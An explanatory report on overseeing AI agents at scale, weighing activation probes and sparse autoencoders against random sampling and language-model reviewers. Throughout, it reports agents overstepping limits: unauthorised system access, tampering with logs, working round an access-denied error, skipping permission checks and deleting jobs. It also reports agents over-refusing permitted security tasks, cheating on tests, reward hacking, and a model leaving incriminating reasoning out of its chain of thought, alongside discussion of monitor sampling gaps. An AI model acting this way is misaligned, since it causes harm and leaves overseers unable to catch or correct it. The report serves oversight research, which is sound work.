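# Whether interpretability methods can help oversee AI agents when there are too many transcripts to read

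## Why the transcripts cannot all be read, and what interpretability offers

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps using tools. It runs code, searches the web or edits files, receives the results, and continues until it finishes. Companies now use agents to write software, process customers' documents and carry out research, often with nobody watching the individual steps. Someone still has to find out, during the run or afterwards, whether an agent did something it should not have. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this with only observing a model's outputs. Developers have begun to apply interpretability methods to agents. Whether an overseer can learn more from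 these methods than from the text alone may depend on the oversight task.

### What a transcript holds and how long it takes to read

Most oversight starts from the transcript, the full record of one agent's run. It begins with the agent's instructions, followed by the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers), its messages, its tool calls and the tools' results. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of agents playing Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest. Each game ran for ten phases, with up to 40 turns in each. In a turn, the agent could message another player, request a list of legal moves, commit its orders or save a note in a diary. The transcripts also included every update on the state of the board.

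Business transcripts have similar parts. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, use the example of a bank whose agents verify identities and pull credit histories for new clients. A complete log would include every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange with another agent. They judge the cost of keeping and processing all of it impractical.

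The Diplomacy study produced 6,400 transcripts of about 50,000 tokens each, a token being a word or a fragment of one. English runs to roughly 0.75 words a token, so one transcript is about 37,500 words long, and a person who reads 250 words a minute needs two and a half hours for it. For the whole set the sum is

6,400 × 50,000 × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 960,000 minutes,

or 16,000 hours. At 2,000 hours to a working year, that is eight years of one person's time, with no allowance for going back over a suspicious passage. It is also a small collection by current standards: the training that generated it cost about $30,000.

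Large developers have far more data to review. In October 2026 OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes to trace what its agents had done without authorisation, at a reported cost of more than $500,000 a day, and The Indian Express noted that the company was already using AI to help sift the data. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* put the reading time at 66 million years without a pause. At ordinary reading speed, that figure assumes about six bytes a word. It therefore treats every byte as English prose, which overstates how much prose machine records contain. But even if only a thousandth of the data were worth reading, it would take 66,000 years to read.

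Routine work also adds to the number of transcripts. According to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below the human total, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If every researcher there did nothing but watch one agent in real time, they would cover less than a third of the agents' activity.

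More readers would not solve everything, because some problems span multiple transcripts. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board in the attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Chetan Arora, a software and security specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that none of the agents looked suspicious individually.

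### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each token it processes as a list of several thousand numbers at each of its layers, and it computes the next token from these numbers, which are called activations. People can't interpret activations by reading them, but the numbers contain information about the text and about what the model is computing, and researchers have found ways to extract some of it.

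An activation probe is a small classifier that detects one chosen property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues recount that early probes tested whether a layer's activations held facts such as the length of a sentence or the grammatical category of a word. To build a probe for oversight, a team would collect passages in which an agent does something the team wants to detect, such as guessing at a password, and passages in which it does not. The team would then run both sets through the model, save the activations, and fit weights that separate the two groups. The simplest probe multiplies each number in a new activation by its weight and adds up the results. For a toy activation of (0.9, −0.2, 0.4) and weights of (2, 1, −1), the score is 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 1.2, so a probe with a threshold of 1 would flag that token. The token scores can be combined into a score for the whole transcript,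 for example by taking the highest or the average.

Real probes have thousands of weights, but the arithmetic is the same, and it takes very little compute once the activations exist. However, somebody must already have thought of the property and found examples of it. Even a probe that separates the training passages well may be responding to the word "password" rather than to guessing. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that researchers need to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

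Sparse autoencoders need no labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that re-expresses each activation *x* as a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero. In the basic form that Yan and colleagues give,

*z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*),

where *W* and *b* are learned numbers and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Training balances two demands: another set of weights must be able to rebuild *x* closely from *z*, and a penalty on the entries of *z* keeps most of them at zero. Each position in *z* is an SAE feature, and many features turn out to match a concept that people can put into words. The main SAE in the Diplomacy study has about 262,000 of them. One became active on references to Napoleon, although nobody had set out to build a Napoleon detector.

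The label "Napoleon" came afterwards. A language model or a person writes such labels after looking at the passages where a feature is most active, so each label is a hypothesis and may be wrong or too narrow. SAEs also produce a lot of data. Yan and colleagues kept up to 100 of the most active features for each token and ended with some six billion values, many times the number of words in all 6,400 transcripts. An SAE alone therefore gives an overseer more to look at, and its features have to be ranked or grouped before they save anyone time.

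Barez and colleagues also survey a newer family of methods that use a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. The overseer then does not need a dictionary of features, but a description may be fluent and still false.

### The agent's own activations and a reader model's

Probes and SAEs can run on the agent's own activations or on another model's, and what they can find depends on which model is used.

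One option is to analyse the activations the agent itself computed as it worked. OpenAI's internal monitoring uses probes this way as a first screen, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. The alternative is to run the finished text through a separate reader model and analyse that model's activations, as the Diplomacy study did. Qwen3-235B played the games and wrote the transcripts, and the SAE ran on the activations that Gemma, a smaller model from Google, produced while processing them. The analysis did not use Qwen's internals, so the Napoleon feature describes how Gemma represents those passages.

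A reader model's activations depend only on the text and the reader. Suppose two models produce the same transcript word for word, one because it is doing the task as asked and the other because its training left it with an aim that it does not write down. The reader's activations are identical for both transcripts, so no probe or SAE applied to them can tell the two agents apart. The agents' own activations may well differ, because they also depend on each agent's weights, so they might reveal what the text leaves out. Someone would still have to find a signal that tracks the hidden aim, and training a probe for it requires known examples of concealment, which are hard to find.

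Text can also go missing after a run. Arora told The Indian Express that roughly one in five agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to tamper with their own activity records. A reader model given an altered record can only organise what that record contains. Activations would not have this weakness if the developer captured them during the run and stored them out of the agent's reach.

The limit on reader models may matter little for much of the backlog. In Arora's account of the Medicare case, in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, the warning sign was that the agent met a refusal and then tried another route. Such behaviour is visible in the tool calls but hard to find among everything else. Reader-model methods therefore compete with every other way of processing text, above all with a language-model reviewer, which is a language model prompted to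 read the transcript and judge whether something is wrong. An SAE on a reader model has no more information than this reviewer, so any advantage must come from lower cost, wider coverage or a more usable form of output.

The two approaches require different access. Using the agent's own activations requires access to its internals, which the developer has, as does anyone who runs an openly released model on their own machines. A bank that rents its agents from a developer normally has no such access. Outsiders can get it by agreement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes contracts of November 2026 under which OpenAI gives four independent assessors access to resources that include saved versions of its models. One of the four, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals. Using a reader model requires much less access. The bank,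 an auditor or a university group can download an open model with a ready-made SAE and run it on any transcripts they hold. However, Srikumar and Nguyen point out that several parties often hold the records of a single deployment and do not share them.

A probe also adds almost no compute, because it uses activations the agent already produces as it runs, whereas a reader model has to process every token of the text again.

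### What overseers need, and what counts as help

Overseers use transcripts for several purposes. One is to estimate how common a known problem is, for which a well-drawn sample may be enough. Screening is more demanding because it means checking every transcript for a known problem and passing the suspicious ones on for closer review. Discovery means finding problems that nobody has yet described. OpenAI's review is partly discovery, since the company says it is looking for unintended activity "beyond the cases we've already found", as quoted by The News International. Once a case is found, somebody has to explain it by establishing what the agent did, in what order and why. Because a probe needs a target, it is a natural candidate for screening and perhaps for estimation. SAEs are a more natural candidate for discovery.

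Four quantities describe how well a screen works. The base rate is the share of all transcripts that are truly bad. Recall is the share of the bad transcripts that the method flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of the harmless ones that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are truly bad, and it follows from the other three:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

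All four require an agreed meaning of "bad". Arora's remark that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against" also applies to measuring monitors.

As a hypothetical example using the Diplomacy numbers, suppose 1% of the 6,400 transcripts (64) are bad. A probe catches 75% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. A language-model reviewer also catches 75% of the bad transcripts but wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. A person then reads every transcript that each method flags, spending two and a half hours on each.

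| Method | Bad transcripts found | Harmless transcripts read | Hours of reading | Hours per problem found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 64 | 6,336 | 16,000 | 250 |
| Imagined probe | 48 | 317 | about 910 | 19 |
| Imagined reviewer | 48 | 127 | about 440 | 9 |

The probe's precision is 13%, which makes the reader's time thirteen times as productive as reading without a guide, but an overseer who has the reviewer available would do better to use the reviewer. An interpretability method therefore helps an overseer only if it finds more true problems per hour of human reading, or per unit of computing cost, than the best text-only method does. The comparison also has to account for how rare problems are. If only one transcript in a thousand were bad, the same probe's precision would fall to about 1.5%, and finding each problem would take about 170 hours.

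Limited compute can reverse the ranking. The reviewer in the example has to process 320 million tokens, while the probe needs only a few thousand multiplications per token on numbers the model has already computed. An overseer with enough compute to run the reviewer on only a tenth of the transcripts might find more with the probe. Monitoring can require substantial compute in practice. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's real-time classifiers for policy violations at first increased the compute needed to run its models by 23%, before a redesign reduced the overhead to about 1%.

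Interpretability may also reduce the hours spent on each transcript. A probe scores each token and an SAE shows where a feature is active, so either may direct the reader to the right page and save most of the two and a half hours. Either may also direct the reader to the wrong page. Yan and colleagues make the related argument that explanations should improve how people perform on a task, not merely seem interpretable to raters.

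## Reading a sample: what it can and cannot establish

The simplest alternative to reading every transcript is to read a random sample. Sampling doesn't require labelled examples, access to activations or trust in a second model. How well it works depends mostly on how common the problem is.

Suppose an overseer reads 400 random transcripts and finds the same fault in 40 of them. The estimated base rate *p* is 10%, with a standard error of

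√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 400) = 0.015.

If 10% of a random sample of 400 transcripts contain a fault, the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%, which is within two standard errors of the estimate. The estimate is nearly as accurate for a collection of ten million transcripts as for one of ten thousand. At two and a half hours per transcript, as in the Diplomacy study, reading the sample takes 1,000 hours. If a fault affects only one transcript in a thousand, estimating its rate with the same proportional accuracy requires about 44,000 transcripts, and a sample of 400 would contain no examples about two times out of three.

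### What a clean sample rules out

A sample with no bad transcripts still puts a ceiling on the base rate. If a share *p* of all transcripts is bad, the chance that *n* random ones are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a sample this clean would come up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

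*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

By the statistical rule of three, an overseer who reads 2,000 transcripts and finds nothing wrong can put the rate of bad transcripts below about 0.15%. In a collection of a million, that still allows about 1,500 bad transcripts. Lowering that limit to 100 bad transcripts would take 30,000 clean transcripts, or 75,000 hours of reading if each is as long as the Diplomacy transcripts.

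The derivation assumes that the reader recognises every bad transcript in the sample. A reader who catches only 75% of them has in effect examined three quarters as many transcripts, so the ceiling in the example rises from 1,500 to 2,000. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, estimates how often a new model will misbehave from how often it does so in simulated conversations, and separates the sample-size problem from the auditing problem. Reading more transcripts solves only the sample-size problem. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Casar cites an example of the auditing problem: by OpenAI's own account, one of its teams noticed unauthorised communication among its models in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but nobody escalated its significance.

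### How rarely a random sample catches a rare problem

Catching bad transcripts is harder than estimating their number. If each transcript has a chance *s* of entering the sample, the chance that at least one of *k* bad transcripts enters it is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

If an overseer reads a random 0.2% of all transcripts and 100 transcripts are bad, the chance of seeing at least one bad transcript is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. For an even chance of seeing one, there would have to be 347 bad transcripts.

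Anthropic has used that rate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a cybersecurity blog's reading of the company's 186-page report, lists how much of each kind of internal traffic Anthropic passes to its automated monitors. The monitors receive all the output that models produce with extended reasoning inside common agent software. The rates for other traffic vary widely, and the last three columns show the chances calculated with the formula.

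| Internal traffic | Sampling rate | Chance of drawing at least one of 10 bad items | Chance with 100 bad items | Bad items needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| Other extended-reasoning output with signs of tool use | 5% | 40% | 99% | 14 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 347 |
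| Everything else | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 3,466 |

According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology outlet, also reports that incidents from cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that traffic, but the two sources may be describing different incidents. ai.rud.is connects the new rating to tests by the UK AI Security Institute in late July, in which ten of 122 runs involved actions against real targets on the live internet. Diario TI also describes earlier tests in which Claude models entered real systems without authorisation.

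These accounts also don't show that a higher sampling rate would have caught the incidents in time. In its own investigation of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic lists several measures that could have helped, including checking internet access beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time. It also says that Anthropic and its evaluation partner could both have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

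The chance of catching misconduct also depends on whether the monitor samples whole runs or single model calls. Anthropic's sampling rates seem to apply to single calls, and one run contains many. If misconduct were visible in ten calls of each of 100 bad runs, the probability of drawing at least one of those 1,000 calls would be 86%, compared with 18% if it were visible in only one call per run.

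These numbers affect the strength of an argument in Anthropic's report, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out step by step. The argument is that a model trying to cause harm would probably make more than one attempt, many of those attempts would occur where monitors operate, and the company would probably detect at least one. At a 25% rate the argument is strong, because three attempts give a better-than-even chance of sampling at least one. At 0.2%, it takes hundreds of attempts to reach the same chance. The low rate may already be out of date, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, describes extending this monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models.

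Reading a sample cannot reveal problems in runs that were never logged, however large the sample. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The deletion itself revealed the problem. Anthropic believes the agent made an honest mistake but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

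Large samples can have the same gap. In a pilot, Anthropic ran an analysis system on about 250,000 conversations for each of three outside partners, Stanford, Oxford and METR. If one of these searches found no cases of a behaviour, the rule of three would put that behaviour's rate below about one in 83,000. But that bound would apply only to users on consumer plans in April and May 2026. The pilot left out business and API customers, who may use agents quite differently.

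### Reading more of the suspicious transcripts

An overseer who has some idea where problems lie can read a larger share of the suspicious transcripts and correct for the imbalance afterwards. Suppose the agent handled passwords or contacted outside systems in 5,000 of 100,000 transcripts. The overseer reads 500 of these high-risk transcripts and 500 of the rest, and finds 25 bad ones in the first group and one in the second.

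The raw rate, 26 in 1,000, is far too high for the whole collection, because half the sample came from a twentieth of the transcripts. To correct it, the overseer counts each transcript for as many as it represents. A high-risk transcript stands for 5,000 ÷ 500 = 10, and a low-risk one stands for 95,000 ÷ 500 = 190. The estimated total is

25 × 10 + 1 × 190 = 440,

or 0.44% of the collection. Averaged over many repetitions, this procedure gives the right answer.

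The best way to divide the reading between the two groups depends on whether the overseer wants to find cases or estimate how many there are. The table compares three ways to divide 1,000 readings, assuming the true rates in the groups are 5% and 0.2%.

| Plan | Bad transcripts found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 4 | 209 |
| 500 high-risk, 500 low-risk | 26 | 196 |
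| 200 high-risk, 800 low-risk | 12 | 169 |

The even split finds six times as many bad transcripts as a random draw but barely improves the estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, where each bad transcript found adds 190 to the estimated total. Even if the overseer had found none there, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 570 bad transcripts in that group. An overseer would therefore get the most accurate rate by reading mostly transcripts that look harmless.

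The overseer can also sample without groups, by giving each transcript *i* its own chance π*ᵢ* of selection, based on a suspicion score, and counting every bad transcript in the sample as 1 ÷ π*ᵢ*. A bad transcript with a 2% chance of selection then counts as 50. The total is an unbiased estimate of the number of bad transcripts, because each one enters the sample with probability π*ᵢ* and adds 1 ÷ π*ᵢ* when it does, so its average contribution is exactly one. The overseer must know every π*ᵢ*, and none may be zero, because reweighting cannot account for problems in transcripts that could never be selected.

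OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* observes that consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic, so the records may contain no examples of them. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, point out that a harmful behaviour occurring once in a million runs will rarely appear in testing but will almost certainly appear after release. An overseer who can run the model may be able to provoke such failures and then correct for having provoked them.

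EleutherAI, a research group, tries this for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. It starts the model off with passages of reasoning that make hacking more likely. To correct for this, it divides each run's weight by how much more likely the passages made that run, so a run made a thousand times more likely counts as a thousandth. The method assumes that a model reasons about an exploit before using it, so the estimate could miss hacks that arise without such reasoning.

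Pernice and Aranguri cite *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which found that this kind of weighting needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Their own method blends a model with a less safety-trained version of itself, measures harmful behaviour in blends where it is common, and extrapolates the trend to the safer model. They report a thirtyfold saving, but this assumes the trend continues into a range where there are few observations to check it against. Neither figure applies to stored transcripts, where the saving depends on how well the suspicion score identifies the bad ones.

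### Choosing transcripts in rounds

A suspicion score can improve as more transcripts are read. OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find what OpenAI calls "high-value data for evaluation". An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a passage, and passages with similar meanings have similar lists. A logistic classifier takes a weighted sum *t* of those numbers and converts it into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*t*). A sum of 2 becomes 88%, and a sum of −3 becomes 5%.

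The name suggests a loop in which a reasoning model labels a small first batch of transcripts, and a classifier trained on those labels scores the whole collection with little compute. The reasoning model then labels another batch, drawn mainly from the high-scoring transcripts, and the classifier is retrained. In the invented collection, a first random batch of 1,000 would contain about four bad transcripts. If the classifier then ranked half of all the bad transcripts in its top 5,000, a second batch of 1,000 from that group would contain about 44.

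OpenAI presents LASER as a way to evaluate safety more efficiently. The natural test is how many more bad cases it finds than random sampling does with the same number of reasoning-model judgements. This kind of loop can get stuck, because a classifier trained on the first problems found will tend to find more of the same. Drawing part of each batch at random reduces that risk. It also gives every case a nonzero probability of selection, so an overseer who records those probabilities can still estimate the rate of bad cases.

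### Checking other tools, and weighting by a probe

Random samples are also useful for checking other methods, because they don't depend on what any tool flags as suspicious. To check a tool's precision, the overseer only has to read the transcripts it flagged. Checking recall takes more reading, because the missed cases are among the unflagged transcripts. The imagined reviewer of the Diplomacy transcripts flagged 48 bad ones and 127 harmless ones, which left 6,225 unflagged, 16 of them bad. An overseer who read a random 300 of the unflagged transcripts would find no bad ones almost half the time. By the rule of three, there could then be as many as 62 missed cases, so the reviewer's recall could be as low as 44%, when it is actually 75%. Lowering that upper limit to 16, the actual number missed, would take a random sample of about 1,170 unflagged transcripts with no bad ones among them.

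An activation probe could reduce the resources this check needs by supplying the suspicion score. The overseer would give every unflagged transcript a small minimum chance of selection and raise that chance with the probe's score. A mediocre probe does less damage here than as an alarm. If an alarm gives a bad transcript a low score, nobody reads it. In a weighted sample, that transcript keeps its minimum chance of selection and gets a large weight in the estimate if drawn, so a poor probe makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

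The probe would also need few examples at first. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested probes trained on one to ten positive examples and found that, on average, adding many negative examples worked better than keeping the two classes balanced. Adding positives generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many generated examples hurt performance. A first random sample may well contain enough bad transcripts to train such a probe. But the paper's tasks were spam and honesty detection, and long agent transcripts may be harder.

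A text-only score can also supply the sampling weights. Using a language-model reviewer to produce them would take a lot of compute, because it would have to read every transcript first. A classifier on embeddings needs little compute, which makes it a stronger alternative to interpretability methods. It is also similar in form to a probe on a reader model. A probe on the agent's own activations has a better chance of adding information, particularly in the search for what a reviewer missed, because a score computed from the same text may well be low for the same transcripts that the reviewer misjudged.

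## Having language models read the transcripts

A language-model reviewer can read every transcript, including the ones a random sample would miss. The overseer describes what to look for in ordinary words, so a new question requires only a new prompt, not a labelled training set or access to the agent's activations. Language-model review is therefore the baseline that probes and SAEs need to improve on.

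### Building and testing a reviewer

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure based on current practice at several evaluation groups, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In its running example, agents solved fewer puzzles than a team expected on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text. The team wanted to know whether the low score reflected the agents' ability or a fault in the test.

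The team first writes down what the analysis is for and how the agents ran, including their tools, instructions and limits. It then puts the transcripts into a database, with the model, task and score attached to each, and removes incomplete runs and personal information. The database in the example held 1,247 transcripts from four models.

Next, somebody reads a few transcripts. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing some at random and others because they look odd, such as runs that succeeded suspiciously quickly. In the example, some agents had declined steps as "too dangerous" and others had stopped halfway. A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed others, because the models worded them differently.

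Reading transcripts turns a vague question into one that a reviewer can answer from the text. The team replaced "Why did the agents fail?" with "Did the agent refuse?" and defined four possible answers: the agent tried in earnest, showed some refusal but made progress, avoided the task without openly refusing, or refused throughout. The reviewer's prompt consists mainly of these definitions. The team gave the reviewer each transcript in full, since an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

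In early trials on a small batch, the reviewer sometimes carried on with the agent's security task instead of grading it, so the team made the prompt clearer. Dubois and colleagues also advise asking the reviewer for an explanation before its verdict, and for the passage that supports the verdict, because reviewers sometimes report content that is not in the transcript.

Before anyone relies on the verdicts, people label a set of transcripts by hand, ideally without seeing what the reviewer decided. The set needs borderline cases and some of the transcripts that the reviewer passed as harmless. In the example, one researcher did the labelling. On 400 samples, the reviewer chose the right one of the four categories 99% of the time and reached an F1 score of 0.998 on whether the agent had refused. F1 combines precision and recall:

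F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The team also found a gap in the definitions when going through the results. Some agents had abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, so the team added such cases to the "indirect refusal" category and ran the reviewer again. Once the reviewer passes this test, the team can run it on the whole collection and check the results against other evidence. For example, if the reviewer labels an agent as struggling, that agent's transcript should also contain more errors than usual.

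The near-perfect score may not carry over to misconduct. Refusal is fairly easy to recognise, and it was probably common in these transcripts. When a problem is rare, precision falls, and F1 falls with it. With 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, F1 is 0.99 if half the transcripts are bad, but if one in a thousand is bad, precision drops to 9% and F1 to 0.17. An overseer looking for rare misconduct therefore has to measure the false-positive rate on many harmless transcripts. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them with no false alarms.

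### Faulty tests and misbehaving agents

AISI used similar methods on 6,390 transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests. Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, had attempted each of 71 puzzles ten times, and many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. The team read some of the failed attempts and counted the messages and tool calls in all the transcripts. It then ran targeted checks, some with keyword searches and others with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model.

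| Problem | How AISI measured it | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| A model refused in almost every message | Counting messages, then reading | About 30% of that model's transcripts |
| The developer's policy warnings appeared | Keyword search | 31% of another model's transcripts |
| Models did not use their tools | Counting tool calls | Three models called a tool in under 75% of their messages |
| Models gave up or asked the user for help | GPT-4.1 | 20–60% of three models' messages on ten unsolved tasks |

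AISI found the most serious fault without a language model. One model had refused in at least 30% of its attempts, so its score was not evidence of whether it could do the tasks. Those transcripts stood out because they were about 800 messages long, and 95% of the agent's messages in them were versions of the same apology. GPT-4.1 was more useful for measuring how often agents gave up, because they did so in many different ways, including a long farewell that began "My dearest friend". An interpretability method therefore has to work better than counts and keyword searches, as well as language models.

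The GPT-4.1 results are less certain than the counts. AISI spot-checked the verdicts but did not measure their error rate, and GPT-4.1 read only the agents' commentary, not their tool calls or chains of thought.

Fixing a problem that a language model finds in transcripts can provide stronger evidence that the finding is correct than checking it against a set of labels. Transluce, a research lab, built Docent, a system that uses language models to analyse transcripts. In 2025 it applied Docent to GPT-4o's attempts at InterCode, a benchmark that evaluators often use to assess cyber risk. Docent found that the agent was trying to use software packages that were missing from the test environment. When Transluce added the packages, the share of tasks solved rose from 68.6% to 78%. GPT-4o is long out of date, but the increase shows that Docent had found a real cause of failure.

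In a later version of the method, described in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a language model answers a question about each transcript, and another step groups the answers, for example by the cause of each failure. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the report cites every run behind each claim, so a person can check it. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how US government evaluators have used similar tools to find agents that cheated on tests.

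OpenAI has used language-model review on a far larger scale, to look for misconduct by the coding agents its employees use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) covers the monitor, which OpenAI described in March 2026. GPT-5.4 Thinking read the conversations within 30 minutes after they ended, including the chain of thought and tool calls, and gave each suspicious one a category and a severity level. The monitor covered tens of millions of transcripts over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because employees were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

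A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team could investigate. If the total was 20 million transcripts, the monitor sent one in every 20,000 to people. The monitor also found incidents that would probably have gone unnoticed. In one, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways to get round it. OpenAI then changed the instructions that had encouraged this behaviour.

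OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's false-negative rate on ordinary traffic. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but people tend to report misconduct that is easy to notice. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, although OpenAI said this test was easier than real deployments in several respects. Without the false-negative rate, we can't infer a maximum number of serious cases from tens of millions of transcripts with no top-level alert.

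OpenAI has also used a monitor to compare models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of simulating 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times for behaviour that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The comparison can still be valid if the monitor misses cases, as long as it misses the same share for both models. If it were a little more than twice as likely to catch Sol's misconduct as Astra's, the true rates could be equal. OpenAI's tests give some reason to worry about this, because Astra was harder to monitor in them.

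### When the chain of thought reveals less

An agent's tool calls reveal many destructive acts, but they show less about its intent. An agent that fails a test on purpose may make the same tool calls as one that can't pass it, so a reviewer may need the chain of thought to tell the two apart.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much seeing the chain of thought helps a reviewer. The reviewer, GPT-5 Thinking, saw different parts of other models' outputs and answered questions to which the researchers had reliable answers. In one set of evaluations, agents were given impossible coding tasks. An agent whose code passed the tests must have cheated, and the reviewer had to say whether it had. The reviewer's score was the share of positive cases it caught multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly passed, so guessing at random scores 0.5 × 0.5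 = 0.25. Across all the evaluations, the reviewer did clearly better with the chain of thought alone than with only the tool calls and answers, and best when it saw everything. It also did better when the chain of thought was longer.

Developers can accidentally train a model to leave evidence of cheating out of its chain of thought. If they penalise a model for writing that it will cheat on a test, it can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. Guan and colleagues tested two kinds of training pressure on chains of thought, using models the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. When they rewarded chains of thought that made the model's later actions hard to predict, the reviewer's accuracy fell sharply. The chains of thought first became much shorter, and some later consisted of filler words such as "Weasel". When they penalised only the mention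 of three topics, one of which was reward hacking, accuracy fell slightly on the impossible coding tasks but not on the other 12 evaluations. The researchers suspect this narrower penalty did little damage because the three topics seldom came up in training.

Monitoring can also become harder without an obvious penalty. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) acknowledged that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper a year earlier that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

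According to the system card, most of the decline comes from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. When Astra wrote more, much of the gap closed, but not all of it. In one test, patients' own guesses at a diagnosis shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the guesses. A reviewer did better on Astra than on Sol when it read only the actions, but generally worse when it read the full transcript, as OpenAI's working monitor does.

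Astra also follows instructions about what to write in its chain of thought much more often than earlier models did. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. OpenAI is still investigating the cause of the increase, but is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training. It stresses that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall, and that the evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which it was instructed to do so.

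Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes a longer-term concern. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes the model's internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token, so the model can do more of its work without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The experts Fortune interviewed mainly worried that other companies would copy the design and extend it until a model's reasoning became completely opaque.

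### Cost, wording and length

AISI paid about £30 to have GPT-4.1 check 90 transcripts for one statement, or 33p each. At that price, checking all 6,390 transcripts for one statement would cost about £2,100, and checking ten million would cost more than £3 million. Newer models have different prices, and the 90 transcripts came from unusually long runs that had used up their token allowance. AISI also sent a separate query for each statement, so the total grew with the number of statements. Putting several questions in one prompt can save money, but Dubois and colleagues list its effect on accuracy as an open problem. Even OpenAI said that extending its monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools carried a "significant compute cost".

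The verdicts also depend on how the overseer words the prompt. Numerical scores often bunch at particular values, such as the ends of the scale. Two models may apply the same definitions differently, so an overseer who switches to a newer reviewer has to validate it again. Dubois and colleagues report that reviewers may favour longer texts and those written by similar models. The preference for similar models matters when a developer uses one of its models to check another.

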